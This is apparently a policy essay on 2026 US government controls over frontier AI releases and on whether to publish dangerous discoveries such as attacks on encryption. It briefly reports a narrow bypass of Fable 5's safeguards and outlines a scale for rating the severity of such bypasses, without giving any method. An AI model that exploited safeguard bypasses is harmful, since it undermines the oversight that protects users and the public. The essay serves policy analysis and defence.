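Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

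At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality as people logged in, so it disabled both models for all customers that day. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that this appears to be the first time the US government has forced a commercial AI product offline.

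The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic later said that officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The administration also worried more broadly that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would misuse such models, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

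There was a reasonable argument for acting fast. The two models are the same underneath, so a bypass that removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have given everyone with an account roughly the capabilities Anthropic was reserving for vetted defenders. Officials who suspected that such a bypass existed could not wait weeks to find out.

Anthropic complied but objected on three grounds:

- The bypass was narrow and produced nothing that people could not already get from other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.
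- No company can make safeguards perfect, so a rule that any narrow bypass justifies a recall would stop nearly all new releases.
- The government had given only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process laid down in law.

The government has not published its evidence, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the problem, but Anthropic's account can be tested. Anthropic reports that when it ran the same tasks on several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same flaws. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both very strong. Amazon took part in the review and could have contradicted this account. On the evidence available, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help.

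Officials did not know this on the evening of 12 June, so a short suspension was easier to defend than a long one. Suppose a million people each lost an hour of saved work a week, worth $40, beyond what they could do with the older models that stayed available. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so the loss would be about $109 million. If the feared attack would do $50 billion of damage, the suspension was worthwhile only if it cut the chance of the attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. It might have done so if the bypass exposed everything Mythos 5 can do, but not if the bypass added nothing to what other public models can do. A three-day suspension to run the comparison would have cost about $17 million, and would have been worthwhile if it cut the chance by just over 0.03 percentage points.

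### Who lost access and who kept it

The suspension affected foreigners most, including allies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, while Cisco and Dragos, an American company that protects industrial equipment, kept Mythos Preview. Constantin concludes that the export rule, not merit, decided who kept access. Fable 5 customers in allied countries lost access to that model along with everyone else.

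Cutting off ENISA's access to the model probably did little to keep it from China or Russia. Allied agencies protect networks that run the same software as American ones, and American companies' offices and suppliers use those networks. An export order that exempted named allied agencies would have let them keep using the model for defence.

The government began to relax the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look actively for security risks, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

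American defenders got Mythos 5 back first. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing the model in July, so at least one allied body had access within weeks.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The filter flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users were still slightly inconvenienced after the suspension ended. The company promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, help from its staff, and computing power. It kept the two-tier arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

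The most useful result may be a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored low on the first two. An agreed scale would let officials match their response to the score. For example, they could ask for a repair within a week if the score was low and suspend access immediately if it was high. A company has a reason to score its own failures leniently, so CAISI or another outside body should do the scoring.

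### GPT-5.6 and a request from the government

On 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to, and gave officials the partners' details. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the restriction as "bad news". On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to a news report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

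The delay was only 13 days, and OpenAI had agreed to it. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, so it may not have felt free to refuse. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July.

### A rulebook that the public cannot read

The voluntary framework that section 3 called for was due on 1 August. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reviewed it at the White House on 4 August. The administration has no plans to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

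What is known comes from people familiar with the meeting and from press reports, which Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, brings together. By these accounts:

- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, without clearly defining either condition.
- Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days, as close to launch-ready as possible.
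- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that records who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access.
- Open-weight models appear to be left out.

Limiting employees' access would reduce the risks of internal use, but a review that begins when a model is nearly ready for launch comes after most of that use. It would be better for developers to consult the government while a model is still under development, as Section 3 allows. The restriction also gives companies a reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme, because their researchers would lose their best tool for up to a month.

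Leaving out open-weight models is harder to justify. Developers cannot withdraw published weights the way they can switch off a closed model, so open-weight models need review before release more than any others. A voluntary American scheme could not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, but it could include American open-weight developers. Some of those developers also dislike the exclusion, and told Nolan that customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

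Critics with different political views have objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, wrote that the country cannot regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Senate Democrats called the administration's approach unpredictable, according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026). Twenty-eight groups asked the president in September to publish the framework, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know whether it allowed companies to share models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

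Some of the secrecy makes sense. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to fail them, and an enemy that saw them could learn which attacks worry the NSA most. But an enemy would learn almost nothing from knowing who decides, how long they have and how a company can challenge the result. The 28 groups accept that some parts may have to stay classified. Publishing the procedure and keeping the tests secret would satisfy most of their demands.

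### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models, though no single step created a licence. Officials set the standard models must meet, influence who gets them early and tell companies when they may release them. Anthropic's experience shows what can happen to a company that displeases those officials. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also describes a "de facto licensing regime". In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick similarly wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

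The administration can correctly reply that the order rules out compulsory licensing and that no law stops a company from releasing a model without asking. But this has mattered less since June, because a company that skips the review risks suddenly losing its product, and its lawyers will advise against taking that risk. The critics seem to be right that the review works like a licence for the few companies with the strongest closed models, though nothing like a licence exists for other developers, including open-weight ones.

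For those few companies, the present system is in some ways worse than a formal licence. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal to a court. But the order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. This leaves room for favouritism, and the Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly lets one political party's committee use a new model before an election. The Center has no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the June suspension may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

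Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises a different objection, that holding models back slows American companies and helps Chinese ones. The delays so far have been short, at 19 days for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6, or about 10% and 7% of the six months by which open-weight models trail. The unpredictability may do more harm, because a foreign bank that lost access to Fable 5 without warning has a reason to choose a model that Washington cannot switch off.

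### The White House accord

After a summer of hacking incidents, the president met AI executives on 29 September, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems. Each also promised to hire independent auditors to check whether these controls work, and to set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort.

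The accord has no means of enforcement, and Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to. It also does not settle who may use a new model or when. The audits could still matter, because an auditor who finds that a company ignored its own warnings would tell the board in writing, making it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know. How much this achieves depends on whether anyone outside the company sees the report.

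The text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law "over time". The same day, the president promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

### The dispute over compulsory review

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to make review compulsory. In a June essay, he compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He thought the executive order should have required tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

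In November, Amodei went further with a plan that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this wait as a legal speed limit on AI that builds AI, and reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Amodei opposes a general pause.

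David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by making them too expensive for smaller competitors to follow. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic.

Sacks had set out his reasons earlier in the autumn. He thinks that safety is the developers' job and that public fear of AI is "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Instead of official approval, he would rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a defective product (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). In October he attacked a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic, because it would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as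 a frontier model. He predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

He has a point about the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 3.3 × 10^24 operations at a calculated cost of $5.6 million, so 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million at the same rate. A well-funded start-up can afford that, and the price keeps falling. But Congress could improve the threshold by raising it every year or by adding a revenue test like the $500 million in the New York and Illinois laws. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so the two sides are closer than the phrase "regulatory capture" suggests.

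The charge of regulatory capture also applies to the existing arrangement. The 28 groups warned that a secret framework known only to the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". A published law would at least let smaller developers see the rules and argue about them. Anthropic has asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, including itself. It could still benefit, because a company that already does extensive testing would spend less on compliance than its competitors would.

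The advantages of liability are that it needs no approval before release and that courts can deal with harms no regulator foresaw. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the threat of one deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and a small company could not cover the damage from a large cyberattack. The EU is combining liability with regulation. Its strict product liability rules, which start on 9 December 2026, will apply alongside the AI Act.

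A compulsory wait is the most contentious part of Amodei's plan because it would not bind foreign developers. If they worked at full speed while American companies waited 60 to 90 days, they could close a third to a half of a six-month gap, and another wait for the next model could close most of the rest. American companies might lose less of their lead than this, since foreign developers learn partly from the American models that the wait would delay. Review before release carries less of this risk because a company can keep developing its next model during the review.

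People also disagree about who should review new models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress and co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency whose decisions the public can question. The NSA has more experience of real attacks, but it also has a use for undisclosed flaws. A civilian agency that made the decisions and bought classified tests from the NSA would combine public scrutiny with the NSA's experience.

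The case for a law now seems stronger than the case against, mainly because the US government has shown that it will intervene without one. A good law would cover only the few most capable developers, make the review procedure public, give reviewers a deadline and let a company challenge a refusal in court. It would let officials suspend a model immediately in an emergency, but only for a few days unless they produced evidence. Such a law may have better prospects once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though Duball reports that President Trump still opposes federal legislation.

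A law would also be only as effective as the staffing of the agency that carried it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model but give it no power to block one. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released four major models a year and each review took 30 days, CAISI would have 20 reviews a year and, on average, between one and two under way at a time, but it might face five at once in a busy month. An agency staffed for the average would then have to let some models through before it had finished testing them.

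## Deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery

Staged release is little help with a discovery such as a method of breaking a cipher, because nobody can withdraw it after publication, whereas a company can withdraw a model. Secrecy can fail too, because somebody else may make the same discovery. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of public-key encryption in 1973, and GCHQ kept it secret. Three researchers at MIT invented it again in 1977 and published it as RSA, which still protects much of the internet. Some secrets last longer. The IBM team that designed a US encryption standard knew a powerful method of attacking ciphers by 1974 and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academic researchers published it about 16 years later.

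### The four choices

A discoverer can publish everything, publish the result without the method, tell only the people who can fix the problem, or tell nobody.

Publishing everything works well when the flaw is in a system that few people use yet. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. Anthropic released the full technical details with working demonstration code. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that, for the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. Publication endangered hardly anyone and let other cryptographers check similar schemes for the same weakness.

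Telling only those who can fix the problem is best when one organisation can make the repair, as Mozilla can for Firefox. Fixing a widely used cipher this way is much harder, because thousands of companies build it into their products and each has to know before it can act. If each company has a 2% chance of leaking the discovery, telling 200 of them makes at least one leak 98% likely.

Telling nobody about a discovery makes sense when it would help attackers and give defenders nothing they could act on, as with a recipe for a weapon. It is a poor choice when the discovery is a flaw in something people rely on, since they will go on trusting it.

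Publishing the result without the method is meant to warn defenders without helping attackers. In March, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. The team, mostly at Google, had found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin. They estimated that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (the basic units of such a machine), nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. They wanted people to replace the cryptography sooner but did not want to publish the circuits that would carry out the attack.

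The team instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. They first committed to one secret circuit by publishing its digital fingerprint. A program then generated 9,000 inputs from the circuit itself, so that the team could not pick easy ones, and tested the circuit on them. The proof showed that the circuit had passed.

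The method stayed secret for two months. Craig Gidney, the team member who found the improvement, describes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) how André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, worked out a similar design from the team's earlier papers. Gidney gives three reasons to expect the same elsewhere:

- Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem.
- Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find.
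- The announcement tells criminals and spies whom to threaten.

An outsider also found bugs in the proof's code that could have let it accept an invalid circuit. Gidney now favours open publication. The timing supports the point about attention, since Gidney made the discovery about ten months before the announcement and nobody published a matching result in that time. This is only one case, but it suggests that announcing a result can shorten the time its details stay secret. The announcement still warned people who need years to change their cryptography, but two extra months of secrecy helped them very little.

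Some results need no special proof. In September 2026, a researcher factored RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number. Scientific American reports that the researcher gave very few details of the method, but anyone could confirm the answer with one division.

### How long a secret is likely to last

If the chance that someone else finds a flaw is p each month, the chance that nobody has found it after n months is

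(1 − p)^n

If p, the monthly chance of rediscovery, is 10%, the discovery stays secret for six months with probability 0.9^6, or 53%, and for a year with probability 28%. Adding a 2% monthly chance of a leak or theft lowers the six-month figure to 47%. Without that added risk, if an announcement doubles the monthly chance of rediscovery to 20%, the six-month figure is 26%.

The monthly chance that secrecy ends may also rise as models improve. If it starts at 10% and grows by two percentage points a month, the chance that secrecy lasts six months is 38%.

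Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same software flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND searched public records for the flaws used by about 200 exploits that a private group had kept secret. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,000 flaws in browsers, Android and the encryption software OpenSSL, and counted how often a second person reported the same one. They estimated that 15–20% are rediscovered at least once within a year.

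| Estimate | Found again within a year | Chance that secrecy holds for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% | 97% |
| Herr and colleagues | 15–20% | 89–92% |
| The illustration above | 72% | 53% |

The studies' estimates of rediscovery differ partly because professional exploit developers look for flaws that others will miss, while many people search popular software with similar tools. Both estimates are probably too low, because neither set of records includes people who find a flaw and secretly use it.

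The estimated chance that others will repeat a discovery should probably be much higher when AI made it, because companies train similar models and try them on the same famous problems. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month, and they separately found the weaknesses in encryption that they reported in December 2026. These examples don't give a reliable rate, since people notice coincidences more than cases where nobody repeated a discovery. A planner can instead ask what the discovery required. If a leading model made it with little human help, other companies' models may soon do the same, and open-weight models may follow after about six months. If it also took rare expertise or a great deal of computing, it should stay secret longer.

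### Nuclear fission, 1939 and 1940

In January 1939, two chemists in Berlin published evidence that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a bomb might be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. In February he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris not to publish measurements of these neutrons. The team published anyway, in March and again in April, and Szilard and other physicists in New York then released their own results. Within days of the April paper, scientists in Germany wrote to their government about nuclear energy, and a German research programme began that month.

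A second attempt, in 1940, went better. The American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which journal editors voluntarily sent papers on uranium before publication. If the committee held back a paper, its submission date could be recorded so that the authors kept credit for the work. Agreement was much easier than in early 1939 because most of the relevant scientists who published openly were by then in countries at war with Germany or sympathetic to those countries.

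The secrecy may have significantly slowed Germany's nuclear project, though historians disagree about how much. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite suits a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested graphite that was not pure enough, and their project relied on heavy water, which was scarce.

Withholding research can also reveal its importance. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An AI company that suddenly stops publishing on one subject could alert a rival in the same way. It can reduce this risk by setting its publication rules before it has anything to hide.

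### The NSA and academic cryptographers

In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the organisers of an academic conference that presenting papers on cryptography might break export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, took legal advice and presented the research anyway. The following year the government imposed secrecy orders on two private inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices, but withdrew both within months, after public protests.

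The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981, a study group under the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group who had received one of the secrecy orders, dissented.

Voluntary review did little to slow open research. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a cipher by its employee Ralph Merkle. Xerox agreed, but someone who had received the paper for review passed it to an activist, who posted it on the internet.

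With hindsight, the researchers were right to publish. Public-key cryptography made secure online shopping and banking possible, benefits that few people could have estimated in 1977. The NSA's judgement was also hard to trust because the agency gathered intelligence by reading other people's messages, which strong public encryption made more difficult. An AI company that sends a discovery to the NSA today has the same reason to want a second opinion.

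### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu has killed about half the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams funded by the US government found mutations that let forms of the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin.

That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods or the mutations. In January 2012 the researchers paused such experiments, and in February participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The board reviewed revised papers in March and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to six for Fouchier's. *Nature* and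 *Science* published them in May and June, respectively.

In the meantime, the board had learned from the revised paper that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died, and experts had argued that knowing the mutations would help countries watch for dangerous strains in birds. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to share the withheld details only with the health researchers who needed them, so partial publication would have kept the details from those researchers too.

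The review started far too late, after the experiments were over, journal reviewers had read the papers, and Fouchier had described the work at a conference in September. The US government responded in March 2012 with a policy for reviewing risky experiments before and during the research. AI companies can learn from this by deciding who will receive a finding before they set thousands of agents to work on a cipher.

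### How the US government weighs a flaw it has found

An American agency that finds a flaw in software may want to use it for spying, while another may want the maker to repair it. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, or VEP, settles the matter. The White House published its current charter in November 2017. It works as follows:

1. An agency that finds or acquires a flaw that is not publicly known reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret.
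2. The secretariat tells the other agencies, normally within one working day. An agency with an interest in the flaw has five working days to agree or object.
3. If agencies disagree, their experts try to reach a consensus. The Equities Review Board approves the result or, if there is still no consensus, votes.
4. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, an agency tells the maker within seven working days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders it at least once a year.

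The board has representatives from ten departments and agencies: the Departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA takes part through the Department of Defense.

The board weighs four kinds of interest. The first is defence, which covers how many people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and whether it can be repaired. The others are the flaw's value for intelligence and policing, the effect on American companies, and relations with other countries. The default is to disclose the flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

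The EternalBlue case shows what the board can get wrong. The NSA reportedly used this flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, the thieves published the exploit in April, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. When the charter came out six months later, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator conceded that such processes are "not infallible", according to SiliconANGLE (2017).

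Outsiders can't easily tell whether agencies follow the default. The government has said it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but it does not publish how many it keeps secret.

### What would have to change for AI companies

The VEP covers flaws that federal agencies learn about, so a company that finds one can avoid the process by not telling the government. Even if the company does report the flaw, the charter allows a non-disclosure agreement to limit what officials may disclose, a gap that Edward Snowden criticised in International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. The simplest solution would be a standard form on which the company permits disclosure when it submits the finding.

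A company also needs some assurance that intelligence agencies will not use its report to attack others before the flaw is fixed. The government could promise not to exploit flaws that companies report. The agencies would lose some opportunities, but they would not have had these if the companies had stayed silent.

Another problem is that the private sector has no seat on the board, as the law firm Wiley notes in *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. For a flaw in a cipher, the government could consult independent specialists with security clearances. Suitable candidates include the 21 experts in the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which Tangermann (2026) describes in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*.

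AI also finds flaws in far greater numbers. Spending half an hour on each of the 948 flaws that OpenAI found in Linux would take the board about 12 working weeks. Most of those flaws need no debate, because the software's maintainers can repair them and nobody has a good reason to wait. The board should see only the hard cases, mainly flaws without a quick repair and general methods that threaten many products.

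It should also revisit those cases more often. At a 10% monthly chance of rediscovery, a discovery has only a 28% chance of staying secret until the yearly review. A monthly review would be more sensible, with disclosure as soon as another team seems close.

Executive Order 14409 provides for a federal clearinghouse for flaws that AI discovers, which could take on the sorting. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure, warned in June that the clearinghouse could either complement existing practice or "quietly compete" with it, depending on how officials set it up. The security company Rapid7 wants the government to update the VEP itself and AI companies to disclose capabilities in a standard way. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) goes further and calls for a coordinated international effort. That would suit ciphers, since banks and governments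 in many countries use the same ones, but each additional government could leak the flaw, and its intelligence service may want to use it.

### Whether the government can forbid publication

American officials have limited power to stop a company from publishing. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to patent applications. If a defence agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep it secret and withhold the patent. Inventors can claim compensation for losses caused by the order, but face up to two years in prison for breaking it. Orders last a year at a time, and about 6,000 have been in force in recent years.

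The Act is a poor tool for controlling a discovery about encryption, because a company doesn't have to apply for a patent and American law doesn't allow patents on mathematics alone. Classification is also of limited use, because officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They have more power over a company that made its discovery under a government contract or with classified data.

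The First Amendment, which protects free speech, sets a high barrier to prior restraint, an order that stops someone from publishing. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying this. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that using export rules to restrain private researchers from sharing their ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional.

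In 1979, a judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on a law specifically about nuclear secrets and on the scale of the danger. It dropped the case six months later, before a higher court could rule on the order, because someone else had worked out similar information and a newspaper had published it.

A court might stop a company from publishing working code that would let criminals empty bank accounts the next day, but it would be much less likely to block a theoretical paper whose danger depends on years of further work. No court has settled which publications about attacks on encryption can be blocked, and an American order would not bind a researcher in Paris or Beijing. Officials will usually have to persuade companies instead. They have some leverage because companies want government contracts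 and saw in June 2026 how quickly an export order can remove a product.

### Google's findings on 1024-bit RSA

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys. RSA's security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. Longer keys are harder to break, and most systems now use at least 2048 bits. NIST no longer allows 1024-bit keys for making new signatures, but still allows them for verifying old ones.

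The first finding makes it cheaper to forge a digital signature. An attacker has to get the owner's signing device to sign about four billion pieces of data that the attacker chooses, and can then forge one more signature without learning the secret key. Another group had already done this in September, taking five months and 1,380 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Google's agents needed 3.2 days and 391 core-years, according to *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026). At one cent per core-hour, the cost would fall from about $121,000 to $34,000.

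This is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the improvement came from better code and organisation, and the agents attacked a software simulation of a signing device. A real device that made 1,000 signatures a second would take 46 days to answer four billion requests, long enough for an attentive owner to notice. For one common way of preparing messages, Google estimated a 1,600-fold improvement over the previous algorithm, but nobody has run that version at a realistic size.

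The second finding is a way to factor many keys with less computation, which would reveal the secret keys themselves. After a preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, each key would take about 30 times less. This wouldn't help an attacker who wanted a single key, but breaking 100 would take only as much computation as breaking about 4.3 keys directly (1 + 100/30). Antipov estimates that factoring one key directly takes 500,000 to one million core-years, which would cost $44–88 million at the same price. The average cost for 100 keys would then be roughly $2–4 million each. Google has not implemented this method, and the saving comes from a mathematical model.

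Google published papers describing both methods, which seems to have been the right choice, mainly because a fix already exists. Owners can switch to longer keys, as standards bodies have told them to do for years. The methods also probably wouldn't have stayed secret for long. A rival group had just demonstrated the signature attack, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude to factor an 896-bit number in September.

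The details also help defenders. The forgery method doesn't work if the signing device computes the hash, a short fingerprint of each message, instead of accepting one from the user. An owner who can't replace an old device immediately may be able to change this setting or limit the number of signatures. If Google had published only the result, that owner would have known about the danger but not these temporary fixes.

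There are two arguments for more caution. First, a few users will remain exposed whatever Google publishes, because some old equipment can't use longer keys and some email systems still accept 1024-bit signatures. Second, the methods might help with attacks on longer keys. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that the September technique lowers the estimated security of 2048-bit and 4096-bit keys in some uses. But *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, so neither argument outweighs the case for publishing. Giving the makers of signing devices a few weeks' private notice would have been a reasonable extra precaution.

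The same reasoning would give a different answer for a practical attack on 2048-bit RSA. Banks, websites and software makers depend on RSA, and many would need years to replace it. The discoverer should tell NIST and the main software makers first and have independent experts confirm the attack. The public should hear soon afterwards that it needs to move to other algorithms. The discoverer should withhold the method for as long as it seems likely to stay secret.

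## How the public was warned about weaknesses in encryption in 2026

A few weeks after Google published its attacks on 1024-bit RSA, the US government faced a harder case because Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in encryption that much of the internet still depends on and cannot replace quickly. Officials and companies chose to warn the public without naming the algorithm or publishing the method. They issued several statements over four days in December 2026, and even specialists struggled to work out how serious the threat was.

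### What public-key encryption protects

With ordinary encryption, two people have to share a secret key before they can talk privately. Public-key encryption removes this need by giving each person a private key, which they keep to themselves, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. A browser and a bank's website can use such keys to agree on a shared secret even if somebody is listening to every message. A private key can also produce a digital signature that anyone can check with the public key, so the browser can tell that it has reached the real bank. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks and city power grids among the things cryptography protects.

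Publishing a key is safe only because some calculations are easy to do and very hard to undo. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography starts from a point on a curve and combines it with itself a secret number of times. Anyone can see the starting and final points, but finding the secret number is very hard. P-256, a curve with 256-bit keys, is one of the most widely used. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. As Sabin and Olson (2026) point out in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*, people trust most encryption because decades of attempts to break it have failed.

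A large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* uses the term in its title for algorithms designed to withstand such a machine. They run on ordinary computers. NIST published the two most important standards in August 2024: ML-KEM, for agreeing on a shared secret, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain searches for nearby points in these grids seem to be hard even for a quantum computer. Many systems now combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, so that an attacker would have to break both.

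### When the companies told the government

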